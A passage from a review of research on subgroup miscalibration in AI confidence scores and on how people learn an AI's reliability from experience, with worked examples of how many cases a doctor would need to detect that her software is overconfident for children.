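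In these comparisons, the size of the error is a poor guide to w. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 500 questions from each of three medical tests and measured how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC was .78 on questions from the US licensing exam, .89 on general health and biology questions, and .51, about chance, on specialist questions. Accuracy was 72%, 81% and 15%, respectively. Low accuracy alone would not have made the confidence scores useless, because the model in the conjecture results above was even less accurate and its confidence still helped to rank its chances. None of five attempts to correct the scores on the specialist questions raised the AUROC above .507.

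She and colleagues then tested five larger models on 200 questions from each test. The AUROC of Qwen3.7-Plus fell from .869 on the licensing questions to .614 on the specialist ones, and those of GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5 fell from above .8 to about .53. The higher figures are rough, because Qwen3.7-Plus got only 11 of the licensing questions wrong. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at close to chance on all three tests, so neither model had a group of questions on which its confidence was reliable.

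*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, tested 25 decision models on 25,626 matched items in 14 languages. Decision models are language models that give a probability for each option in a list, for example when judging whether a request is harmful. Outside English, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. On reasoning tasks both fell by 1.4 points, so overconfidence did not grow, but on safety tasks in Swahili it grew by 11.6 points.

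Many applications accept an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold. When Du and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of accepted answers were right in English, only 90% were right in Tamil at the same threshold, which doubles the errors. The Tamil scores were too high and also somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from .895 to .853). Experience with one model may not carry over to another, since the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on items that people had translated but by only 0.6 on items that a language model had translated, so model-translated tests can make the problem look smaller than it is.

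Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked language models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Calibration was best in English, whether they measured confidence by the models' internal probabilities, the consistency of repeated answers, or the numbers or words the models used to express it.

Some reported subgroups are too small to conclude much from. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly underconfident overall, but in cases where signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, its confidence averaged 72.8% and its accuracy was 44.4% (four of nine answers). If each answer really had a 72.8% chance of being right, the model would still get four or fewer right about 7% of the time.

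### Medical and other classifiers by group

A classifier can pass the usual overall tests and still be miscalibrated for a group of patients. For example, *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients the hospital will admit. On a test set of 77,481, its expected calibration error (ECE) was .014, and its AUROC was about .81 for both patients under 65 and older patients. The hospital admitted 31% of the younger group and 56% of the older group. These figures can't show whether the predicted chances of admission were too high for one age group and too low for the other.

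Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, examined whether software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is miscalibrated for some groups of patients. They tested the three best entries from a 2020 competition on the competition's 10,982 test images and on 603 images from a New York cancer centre, using a method that can search for miscalibrated groups without being told which groups to check. The models often overestimated risk and had calibration problems on new data. However, the New York images included so few patients with darker skin that the researchers limited their analysis of skin tone to the two lightest of six types. The patients least represented in training data may also be those for whom calibration cannot be measured.

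Other groups show little or no such problem. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the number of events matched the number predicted for Black, White, female and male patients, although the model ranked risk slightly better for Black patients than for White ones (.712 against .689 on a measure equivalent to the AUROC). Totals can match even when a model predicts too many events at one level of risk and too few at another, but the average calibration error was also small for every group. It was somewhat higher for Black patients (.015) than for the others (.008 to .012).

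*Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* found that predictions were generally better calibrated for White participants than for Black and Hispanic participants. The researchers selected participants partly by whether they had cancer, so the result allows a comparison between groups but does not show how wrong the predicted risks would be in the population.

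*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) checked a deepfake detector by comparing the expected calibration error (ECE) for the worst demographic group with the ECE for all frames. It reports a null result, but the test videos showed only 70 people. Many frames of the same person provide much less evidence than as many frames of different people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

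### Groups without a name

All these studies began with named groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead trained a program to find regions where a model's confidence was consistently too high or too low, using only the inputs, the scores and whether each answer was right. They first tried it on simulated data with three clusters, whose values of b were −1, 0 and +1. The pooled calibration curve looked almost perfect because the errors cancelled across clusters, but the program recovered the pattern without being told which cluster each case belonged to.

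They then applied it to 12 language models on four sets of questions, giving 48 combinations. In 18 of these, the ECE in the worst region was at least .06 higher than the overall ECE, and that region contained 41% of the test cases on average. Other combinations showed mostly the same bias in every region. The models had not had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the proportions may differ for the products people use.

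One model, Qwen3-8B, had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The data was already divided into questions about helpfulness and questions about harm, but the regions the program found revealed much larger errors than that division did. If a doctor's software behaved this way, she could compare adults with children, and portable machines with fixed ones, and find no difference, even though the software's confidence was too high for a large share of her patients.

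## What people learn from experience about an AI's confidence and errors

A doctor whose software is overconfident about children has to learn how much to correct its confidence score and for which patients. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. In some experiments, the AI's confidence is misleading in the same way for every case. In others, the AI shows no confidence score, and people have to work out which cases it gets wrong.

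### One correction for every case

In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, which is of the first kind, people judged an AI's verdicts from its confidence score alone. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four AIs, which were equally accurate but gave different confidence scores. The table shows each AI's median score for right and wrong verdicts, and how often participants judged its verdicts correctly.

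| AI | Median score when right | Median score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The best strategy was to accept the overconfident AI's verdicts only when their confidence scores were above about 75%, and the underconfident AI's when they were above about 25%. Participants learned these shifted cutoffs as well as they learned the standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end.

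The reversed AI gave higher confidence scores to its wrong answers. Participants using it began below chance because they took a high score as a sign that it was right. In the last 20 trials, 44% of this group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of the people using the other three AIs.

Few real scores are as easy to learn from as those in Li and Steyvers's study. The distributions they used imply that the standard AI was right more than 99% of the time when its score was 70%, and almost never when its score was 30%. A person who knew the best cutoff could therefore judge 97% of the verdicts correctly, and almost every outcome was good evidence of where the cutoff lay. A doctor learns much less from a single error that her software makes with 90% confidence.

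### Baseline trust and confidence sensitivity

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which each person has a baseline trust, b, and a confidence sensitivity, w:

log-odds that the AI is right, in her view = b + w × log-odds of its score

This has the same form as the calibration curve for a group of cases, but it describes how accurate a person believes the AI is, rather than its actual accuracy. When b is 0 and w is 1, she takes every score at face value, and when w is 0, she ignores the scores.

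Both numbers change after each outcome:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log-odds of the score

Here v is her estimate of the chance that the AI was right, and g is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Their difference is the prediction error from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The learning rates α_b and α_w can each have one value after the AI's right answers and another after its wrong ones.

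Suppose a user starts with b at .6 and w at .7, close to the model's estimates for the average participant, and all her learning rates are .1. The AI shows 90%, which has log-odds of 2.2, so she gives it an 89% chance of being right. When it is wrong, her b falls to .51 and her w to .50, and the next time she sees 90% she gives the AI an 83% chance. If the AI had instead been wrong at a score of 10%, her b would have fallen only slightly and her w would have risen, because an error at a low score is a reason to rely more on the score.

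In the fitted model, w, the weight people gave the AI's confidence, started at around .5 and rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 for people using the standard, overconfident and underconfident AIs. Baseline trust fell to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose to 2.5 with the underconfident one. The values for the overconfident AI imply that people ended up accepting its verdicts when its confidence score was above about 66%, so they had corrected for most, but not all, of its overconfidence.

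These estimates depend on how the model interprets "Correct" and "Wrong", the only two answers participants gave. It assumes that someone who thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being correct will answer "Correct" 80% of the time. Someone with the same belief who always chose the likelier answer would appear to hold a more extreme belief. So w reflects both how informative people think the score is and how consistently they act on it.

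With the reversed AI, w averaged −2.15 at the end for people who had learned and .01 for those who had not. On average, the non-learners had therefore stopped using the score, which is at least better than following a reversed one. But the group may also have included some people who still trusted high scores and others who had begun to distrust them.

Li and Steyvers attribute the split between learners and non-learners to learning rates. After the AI's wrong answers, the learning rate for w was .50 among learners and .015 among non-learners. After right answers, the rates were .14 and .04. But the researchers had sorted people into these groups by their accuracy late in the study, so such a difference was bound to appear. It doesn't explain why only some people changed their minds about the score.

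A single b and w cannot describe someone who trusts a score for adults and distrusts it for children. If the wrong answer at 90% in the example above had been about a child, the user's trust in the next 90% for an adult would still have fallen from 89% to 83%. After many patients of both kinds, her b and w would settle on values that fit the mixture. She would need a separate b and w for each group to treat them differently. With a separate b for each group and a shared w, she could learn that the software was less accurate for children at every score, but not that its score was less informative for them.

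The benefit of treating two kinds of case differently depends on how their confidence scores differ. Suppose half the trials in the dot experiment had used the standard AI's scores and half the overconfident AI's, with labels showing which was which. A participant who ignored the labels and used a single cutoff between 60% and 70% would have been right about 92% of the time, compared with 97% for someone who used the best cutoff for each AI. She would have had little reason to suspect that she was missing anything. If reversed scores had replaced the overconfident ones, ignoring the labels would have left her at 50% accuracy, so she would have had much more to gain from using the labels. But she would also have had to learn to use reversed scores, which 44% of the people who saw only those scores failed to do.

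### Noticing a bad score without outcomes

Participants in the dot experiment saw the right answer every time. In another study, people who did not get outcome feedback mostly failed to notice that an AI's confidence was too high or too low. In that study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people tried to identify cities from photographs. For each photograph, they chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

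Afterwards the researchers asked whether the AI's confidence had been too low, about right or too high. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one answered correctly, fewer than random guessing would produce. Most thought the confidence was about right. They also acted on it. People with the overconfident AI adopted its suggestions more often than people with the well-calibrated AI did, and people with the underconfident AI did so less often. The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5.

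The two studies differ in more than feedback. In Li and colleagues' study, the miscalibration was only 10 points and people were asked to describe it, whereas the participants who judged dots only had to act on it. A person can learn to discount a score without being able to say that it is too high. In a second experiment with 126 more people, about three-quarters recognised the miscalibration after the researchers told them about it and showed them the outcomes, so we can't tell how many would have noticed it from the outcomes alone.

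Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of outcomes more directly. Their participants answered reasoning questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the condition. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not follow the always-right assistant more often, even though an assistant that is always wrong should be the easiest kind to catch.

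What people learned from feedback did not fully protect them from being misled. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the always-wrong assistant's success rate in changing students' minds fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, then rose to 61% in the fifth. Jones and colleagues had chosen the first four questions because the students felt sure of their answers, and the fifth because they felt unsure. Four bad experiences made the students more sceptical, but they still gave in more often when they doubted their own answer. A doctor could similarly learn to overrule her software on X-rays she finds easy but keep deferring to it on difficult ones, where she most needs to know how reliable it is.

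The same students had a fairly accurate idea of the assistant's record. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 how often it had said incorrect things, they gave the always-right assistant 3.0 on average, the half-right one 4.6 and the always-wrong one 5.6. So people can know roughly how often an AI errs and still follow it when they are unsure.

### Learning where an AI errs

A doctor whose software fails mainly on one kind of patient needs to know its error boundary, meaning which cases it gets wrong and which it gets right, and not just its overall error rate. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), which shares its title with the 2025 paper on calibration, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested how well people learn such boundaries.

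Online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that worked out the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

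In the simplest conditions, Marvin was wrong about every object that had a particular pair of features, such as small circles, and right about all others. One worker's first rule for overriding Marvin was too narrow because it included colour, which didn't matter. After losing money on a small red circle, she began overriding Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override Marvin on those too, and made one more mistake on a red one. After about round 45 she treated all small circles alike and made few mistakes.

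Workers earned more when one pair of features described Marvin's errors (such as "red squares") than when two pairs did (such as "red squares and small circles"). They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible boundaries to consider. Both results suggest that the doctor's problem is hard, since an X-ray and a patient record contain far more features than Marvin's objects.

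A boundary like "small circles" is a cue interaction, but a worker who looks at only size or only shape will still find part of the pattern. If all combinations of size and shape are equally common, Marvin is right about every large object and half the small ones, and about every square and half the circles. Bansal and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI that errs for older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. If all four combinations were equally common, neither age nor blood pressure alone would predict its errors. The boundaries they tested were easier than this.

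They then made the errors less predictable. In one condition, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the boundary, and in another about 70%, but he was always right about those outside it. In both conditions, the share of workers who made the best choice still rose over time. In the last condition, he was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside it, and the share stayed close to 50%.

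Most real AI systems are like the last condition, because they make some errors on every kind of case. In the earlier X-ray example, the software was wrong for 40% of children and 7% of adults at the same score, a smaller difference than the one Marvin's users failed to learn. When the AI makes errors on both kinds of case, a mistake on a large square looks like evidence against a worker's correct suspicion that it errs more often on small circles.

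The payoffs may have contributed to this result. When Marvin made no errors outside the boundary, accepting its answer there earned 4 cents each time. When it was right 85% of the time, accepting earned an average of only 1 cent, because the rare errors cost so much. A worker who gave up and pressed the button for every object would have lost very little. Some of those who seemed not to learn may have decided that relying on Marvin wasn't worth the risk.

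Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 workers for each condition, then discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who tried but could not find the pattern. The rising curves therefore describe the more successful workers, and a typical group of users might learn less.

Errors can also look random to a person when they aren't. Bansal and colleagues point out that an AI may use information the user doesn't have, so it can distinguish cases that look the same to the user. If a program errs on images from one machine, and the doctor's screen does not show which machine took each image, she will see errors scattered among patients of every kind. To her, the error boundary is as noisy as Marvin's was in the condition where people failed to learn it.

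### An error pattern that users could see but not describe

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, asked users directly what kinds of error an AI had made. The 58 participants were volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps Alzheimer's researchers by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in videos of blood vessels in mouse brains. They judged 40 videos with an AI's recommendations and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged 40 more with recommendations but no answers.

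The AI judged 75% of the videos correctly for every group, but the type of error it made differed between groups. For one group, the errors were split evenly between stalled and flowing vessels. For another, the AI was wrong on 9 of every 20 stalled vessels and 1 of every 20 flowing ones. For a third, it was wrong on 1 of every 20 stalled vessels and 9 of every 20 flowing ones.

A user does not know in advance whether a vessel has stalled, but she can see what the AI recommends. In the second group, the AI labelled 12 of the 40 vessels in each set "stalled" and was right about 11 of them (92%). It labelled the other 28 "flowing" and was right about 19 (68%). The recommendation was therefore a cue to its own reliability. The third group had the same figures with the two labels swapped. Users only had to notice that one of the AI's two answers was much more reliable than the other, without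 finding a hidden feature or combining two cues.

Most participants did not notice the pattern in the AI's errors, or at least could not describe it afterwards. When Inkpen and colleagues asked whether they knew what types of errors the AI was making, 72% said no or were unsure. Of the 33 people in the two unbalanced groups who answered a question about the direction of the errors, 9 got it right, 3 chose the wrong direction and 21 thought the errors were equal. People in these groups chose "equal" about as often as people in the balanced group, where it was the right answer.

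The sample is small, and users answered after 40 videos without feedback, by which time they may have forgotten some of what they saw. But the result is consistent with the failure with Marvin, because this AI also made errors in both kinds of recommendation, 8% of the time in one and 32% in the other. Seeing 40 outcomes was not enough to make that difference obvious.

The pattern of errors still affected how well people did. Users accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the AI's errors were mostly false reports of stalls than when they were mostly missed stalls. People on this site were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could often see that a reported stall was false. They didn't need to know which errors the AI tended to make to benefit from this. Similarly, a doctor who is good at reading children's X-rays might catch most of her software's mistakes on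 them without ever realising that its scores for children were too high.

### How beliefs carry over from one task to the next

People may also apply what they learn about one kind of case to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, with 240 participants and a simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. The assistant showed no confidence score.

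People who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. This happened even though the tasks, which included pictures, grammar and trip planning, were obviously different and the researchers asked for a new estimate at the start of each one.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because a person who knows nothing about an assistant can reasonably take its success at one task as some evidence about the next. The 3-point figure may also be too high, because people who are generally optimistic about AI will give high estimates for both tasks even if nothing carries over. In the same data, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8 points higher. A further analysis provides better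 evidence of carry-over. The researchers had randomised the order of the tasks, and when the analysis left out people's own earlier estimates, the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted their starting beliefs about the next one. So at least some of the carry-over came from what people had seen.

Starting beliefs matter more if people are slow to revise them. The researchers compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule prescribes:

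change in belief = (f − m) / (n₀ + t)

Here f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the ideal learner's belief before that trial, and t is the number of outcomes so far. n₀ is the strength of the starting belief, measured as the number of past cases it is worth. Biswas and colleagues estimated n₀ by asking people how their belief would change if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

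On average, people changed their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribed. Suppose a user believes that an assistant is right 60% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten cases. She then sees it succeed on only three of ten grammar questions. By Bayes' rule her belief should fall to 45%, but if it moved half as far, it would fall only to about 52%. Similarly, a doctor with a high opinion of her software who switched from treating adults to treating children could keep much of that opinion after her first ten child patients, even if she learned the outcome for each.

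### Whether it matters which tasks go wrong

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

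The average bid for a chance at 50 cents was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. For someone who cared only about expected earnings, a bid of 27 cents would imply a 54% chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents a 42% chance. By that measure, people's expectations fell by only 12 percentage points while the tool's observed success rate fell by 40, from 90% to 50%. However, the bids also reflect any dislike of risk and, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, doubts about their own ability.

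The average bid did not differ significantly according to which diagrams the tool had failed on. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because such failures are more surprising. But an average over all the new diagrams cannot show whether people had learned where the tool fails. Someone who had seen it fail on simple diagrams might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and her average could match that of someone who had learned nothing. To find out, the researchers would have to compare each group's bids on simple diagrams with its bids on complex ones.

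They also suggest that researchers vary how easy an error pattern is to notice, for example by making failures depend on unusual characters in a diagram's labels instead of on how complex the diagram is. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on how people understand an AI's behaviour, likewise notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Confident errors on one type of question

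In the experiment closest to the doctor's problem, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, 2023) showed people an AI's answers to a series of questions of two labelled types, with a confidence score for each answer. Participants then judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and immediately learned whether the AI was right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

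In the basic version, one group saw 60 answers with reasonable confidence scores. The AI was right 70% of the time, with scores from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that answers 11 to 15 were all wrong with a confidence of at least 70%. After these five errors, the second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%, even though the scores were as good as before.

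People reacted much less to five right answers given with low confidence. This difference could affect what a doctor learns about her software's reliability for a subgroup of patients. If the software is calibrated overall but overconfident for children, it must be slightly underconfident for adults. She will probably notice the errors on children more than the fact that the software is right about adults slightly more often than its confidence suggests.

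The researchers then mixed mathematics and trivia questions, labeled by type, and had the AI make confident errors on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. The difference was statistically significant, so people did take the type into account. But the drop on the other type was still 56% as large, even though the AI had made no confident errors there.

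The accounts of learning compared earlier predict a carry-over of one half if people add up separate strengths, one third if they learn like a configural-cue network, and none if they learn separate rules. The result is closest to the prediction for adding up strengths and is evidence against completely separate rules, at least for the average participant. It can't distinguish between the accounts much further, because the predictions are about expectations at a single confidence level, while the bets covered all levels.

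The fall in bets shows that participants became less sure whether the AI was right, but not necessarily that they trusted it less. They bet on their own judgment, which could be that the AI was wrong, so someone certain that its confident mathematics answers were false could have bet the full 10 cents against them.

The analysis also does not establish what people learned about the confidence score. It compares average bets on the two types, so it can show that people became more cautious about mathematics in general, which could be a lower b for mathematics in the trust model. To show that people had learned an interaction, the analysis would need to test whether differences between high and low scores affected their judgments less for mathematics than for trivia, which would be a lower w. Dhuliawala and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this.

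Even then, the experiment would test how people react to a burst of errors. In the basic version, the AI's confidence became reliable again after the fifth error, so a person who kept distrusting it was making a mistake. The doctor's software, however, gives a score that stays less reliable for children for as long as she uses it. The question is whether she gradually comes to trust it less for children than for adults.

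None of these experiments made an AI's displayed confidence consistently informative for one labelled kind of case and consistently uninformative for another. The dot task could easily be adapted to do this by showing the dots on a grey background in half the trials and a white one in the other half, with a confidence score that predicted the AI's accuracy only on grey. If researchers estimated b and w separately for each background, they could see whether people had learned to rely on the score less on white or had only lowered their trust in general. Two comparison groups, each seeing only one background, would show how much of any shortfall in learning came from having to distinguish the two backgrounds.

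In Edgell and colleagues' experiments with coloured figures, when size changed only the validity of colour, students still relied on colour about two-thirds as much where it was useless as where it was informative. If people treated an AI's confidence score the same way, and high and low confidence were equally common, they would back the AI in 75% of high-confidence cases and 25% of low-confidence cases on the grey background. On the white background, where the score was uninformative, they would still back it in 67% of high-confidence cases and 33% of low-confidence cases.

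## When unaided experience can reveal an unreliable subgroup

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw case after case and soon learned the right answer to each. A doctor who depends on unaided experience may get too few of the relevant cases, or too few of the answers. Suppose a tenth of her patients are children and her software behaves like the earlier example: its "90%" is right nine times in ten overall, but only 60% of the time for children and about 93% for adults. She can find this out only if five things are true:

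1. She sees enough children whose X-rays get this score.
2. She learns whether the software was right about them.
3. She can see what defines the subgroup, in this case the patient's age.
4. She thinks of sorting her cases by age.
5. She remembers roughly how often the software was right and wrong in each group.

### How many cases she needs

Suppose first that she keeps perfect records. She can then compare the software's error rate on children with the 10% that a score of 90% implies, using an exact binomial test to decide how many errors should make her suspicious. She wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the score is accurate for children, and at least an 80% chance of noticing if the software is right about only 60% of them. The smallest sample that meets both requirements is 13 children, and she should become suspicious if the software makes four or more errors. She would see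 that many errors 3.4% of the time if the error rate were 10%, and 83% of the time if it were 40%.

Thirteen is a small number, but most of her cases don't count towards it. The number of cases she has to see, on average, is

N = n / (q × s × f)

where n is the number the test requires, q is the subgroup's share of all cases, s is the share of cases with this score, and f is the share whose outcomes she learns. If half of all cases have the score and she learns every outcome, she needs 13 / (.1 × .5 × 1) = 260 cases. If she learns only 30% of the outcomes, she needs about 870. The table also gives the figures for some harder problems.

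| Unreliable subgroup | Subgroup cases required | Total if she learns every outcome | Total if she learns 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases, "90%" is right 60% of the time | 13 | 260 | 870 |
| 2% of cases, right 60% of the time | 13 | 1,300 | 4,300 |
| 10% of cases, right 80% of the time | 78 | 1,560 | 5,200 |
| 10% of cases, right 60%, one of 20 possible groupings | 24 | 480 | 1,600 |
| 2% of cases, right 60%, one of 20 possible groupings | 24 | 2,400 | 8,000 |

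In the third row, the software is wrong about 20% of these children. That is still twice the rate its score implies, but she would need six times as many cases to notice this smaller gap.

The last two rows are for a doctor who does not know to look at age and checks 20 possible groupings. If she applied the four-error rule to 20 separate groups of 13 patients, and the score was accurate for all of them, she would have an even chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance to 5%, she can allow each group only a 0.25% chance. She then needs 24 children and at least eight errors among them.

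Assuming that half of all cases have the same score is generous, because most software uses many different scores. She would have to treat everything from about 85% to 95% as "90%", losing some precision. At ten such X-rays per shift, she would also need 26 shifts to see 260 cases and 87 to see 870. If the developer updates the software in the meantime, she may learn little about the new version from her earlier cases.

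### Most of the confident errors are on adults

After 260 cases with every outcome known, she will have seen a score of 90% about 130 times. On average, these cases divide as follows:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 8 | 5 |
| Adults | 109 | 8 |

Children account for 5 of the 13 errors but only 13 of the 130 patients. That difference is easy to see in a table, but the doctor has only her memory. If she recalls the software's confident mistakes and looks for what those patients had in common, she will notice that most of them were adults. The pattern is much harder to notice for the 2% subgroup. The 1,300 cases she needs would include about 5 confident errors inside the subgroup and 60 outside it, so she could remember every error and still see no pattern.

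She therefore has to remember the right answers as well as the wrong ones, and right answers are less likely to hold her attention. In *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback during category learning*, Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021) examined six sets of eye-tracking data. Even while reading feedback, people looked selectively at the features that mattered for the task. They studied the features more after an error than after a right answer, and they increasingly skipped the feedback altogether as the experiments went on. A doctor who does not yet think of age as relevant may not notice it when an outcome arrives, especially if the software was right.

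A patient's age is at least in the record. But the regions of overconfidence that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's program found did not match any label a user could look up. For such a region, the third condition fails no matter how many cases the user sees.

### Outcomes that never arrive

The calculation treats the 30% of outcomes she learns as a random sample. In practice, some kinds of outcome are much harder to learn than others. Jones and colleagues point out that people who follow financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time for the result. When a job application fails, the applicant can't tell whether the AI's advice was the cause, because many other things could have gone wrong. Some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

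In the same study, people who received no outcome feedback could not tell an assistant that was always wrong from one that was right half the time. They rated both 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the assistant had been wrong. They rated the assistant that was always right a little better, at 3.0.

Most research on how people make decisions with AI has not given them a chance to learn this way. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) surveyed 124 such studies and found only six that provided outcome feedback. The paper also notes that learning is harder when feedback is noisy, when it is delayed, and when people can't see features that predict the outcome, and the doctor faces all three problems.

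Users can learn more by checking answers themselves, but they tend to check the ones that already look wrong. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed novices making charts with ChatGPT and found only three attempts to verify the data. Participants mostly checked when they could see a problem in the chart. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66% of employees trusted a language model's output without checking it.

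This habit hides the errors the doctor needs to see. Suppose she orders a scan whenever the software's score is low, but follows up only one in 20 of its answers at 90%. She then needs 5,200 cases to learn the outcomes for 13 children with that score. By then the software will have been confidently wrong about 104 children, and she will have heard about five of them. Meanwhile, she will keep seeing from her scans that low-scoring answers are often wrong, which is a good reason to trust the score in general.

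She may do even worse if she checks confident answers only when she disagrees with them. Suppose she finds children's X-rays hard to read, so she disagrees with three-quarters of the software's errors on adults but only a tenth of its errors on children. Of the 13 confident errors in 260 cases, she would discover about six on adults and probably none on children. The software would seem to her to be better with children.

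Some selective feedback is less harmful. As described earlier, emergency doctors hear mostly about patients who have done badly. Suppose our doctor learns the outcome for 60% of the software's wrong answers at this score but only 20% of its right ones. Among the outcomes she hears about, the software will be wrong for 18% of adults and 67% of children. Both figures are far higher than the error rates among all her patients, so she will trust the software too little. But the odds of an error are still about nine times as high for children as for adults, as they are among all her patients, because the selection triples the odds in both groups. She can still find the subgroup if she is as likely to hear about a child as about an adult with the same result. She may not hear about the sickest children at all if the hospital transfers them elsewhere.

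### What people put in place of a missing outcome

Missing outcomes would do less harm if people left them out of their calculations. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) tested how people learn to make decisions from selective feedback. Selective feedback did not impair their performance, contrary to a common worry. But people reconstructed what they took away from the task using their general knowledge of it, rather than keeping a plain record of the outcomes they had seen.

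In a later study, *Living and Learning* (2012), participants played a recruitment officer who found out whether applicants were suitable only if they hired them. Participants who hired fewer people came to believe that fewer of the applicants were suitable, so they seem to have assumed that the applicants they rejected were unsuitable. Participants also kept incorrect beliefs they had before the task, because they chose applicants in a way that appeared to confirm those beliefs.

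A doctor who accepts the software's answer presumably expects it to be right. If she learns 30% of the outcomes and remembers all the others as successes, she will recall only 30% of the software's errors. The software was wrong for 40% of children, so she will recall errors for 12% of them. That is close to the 10% implied by the score, so the software will seem calibrated for children. For adults, she will recall errors in only 2% of cases. Comparing the two groups would still reveal a large difference, but she would have no obvious reason to compare them, because the software would not seem to have a problem with either group.

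A person who doesn't see the outcome can also check the AI against her own opinion. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they know little about its accuracy. Participants with no information about the model's performance judged it partly by how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident.

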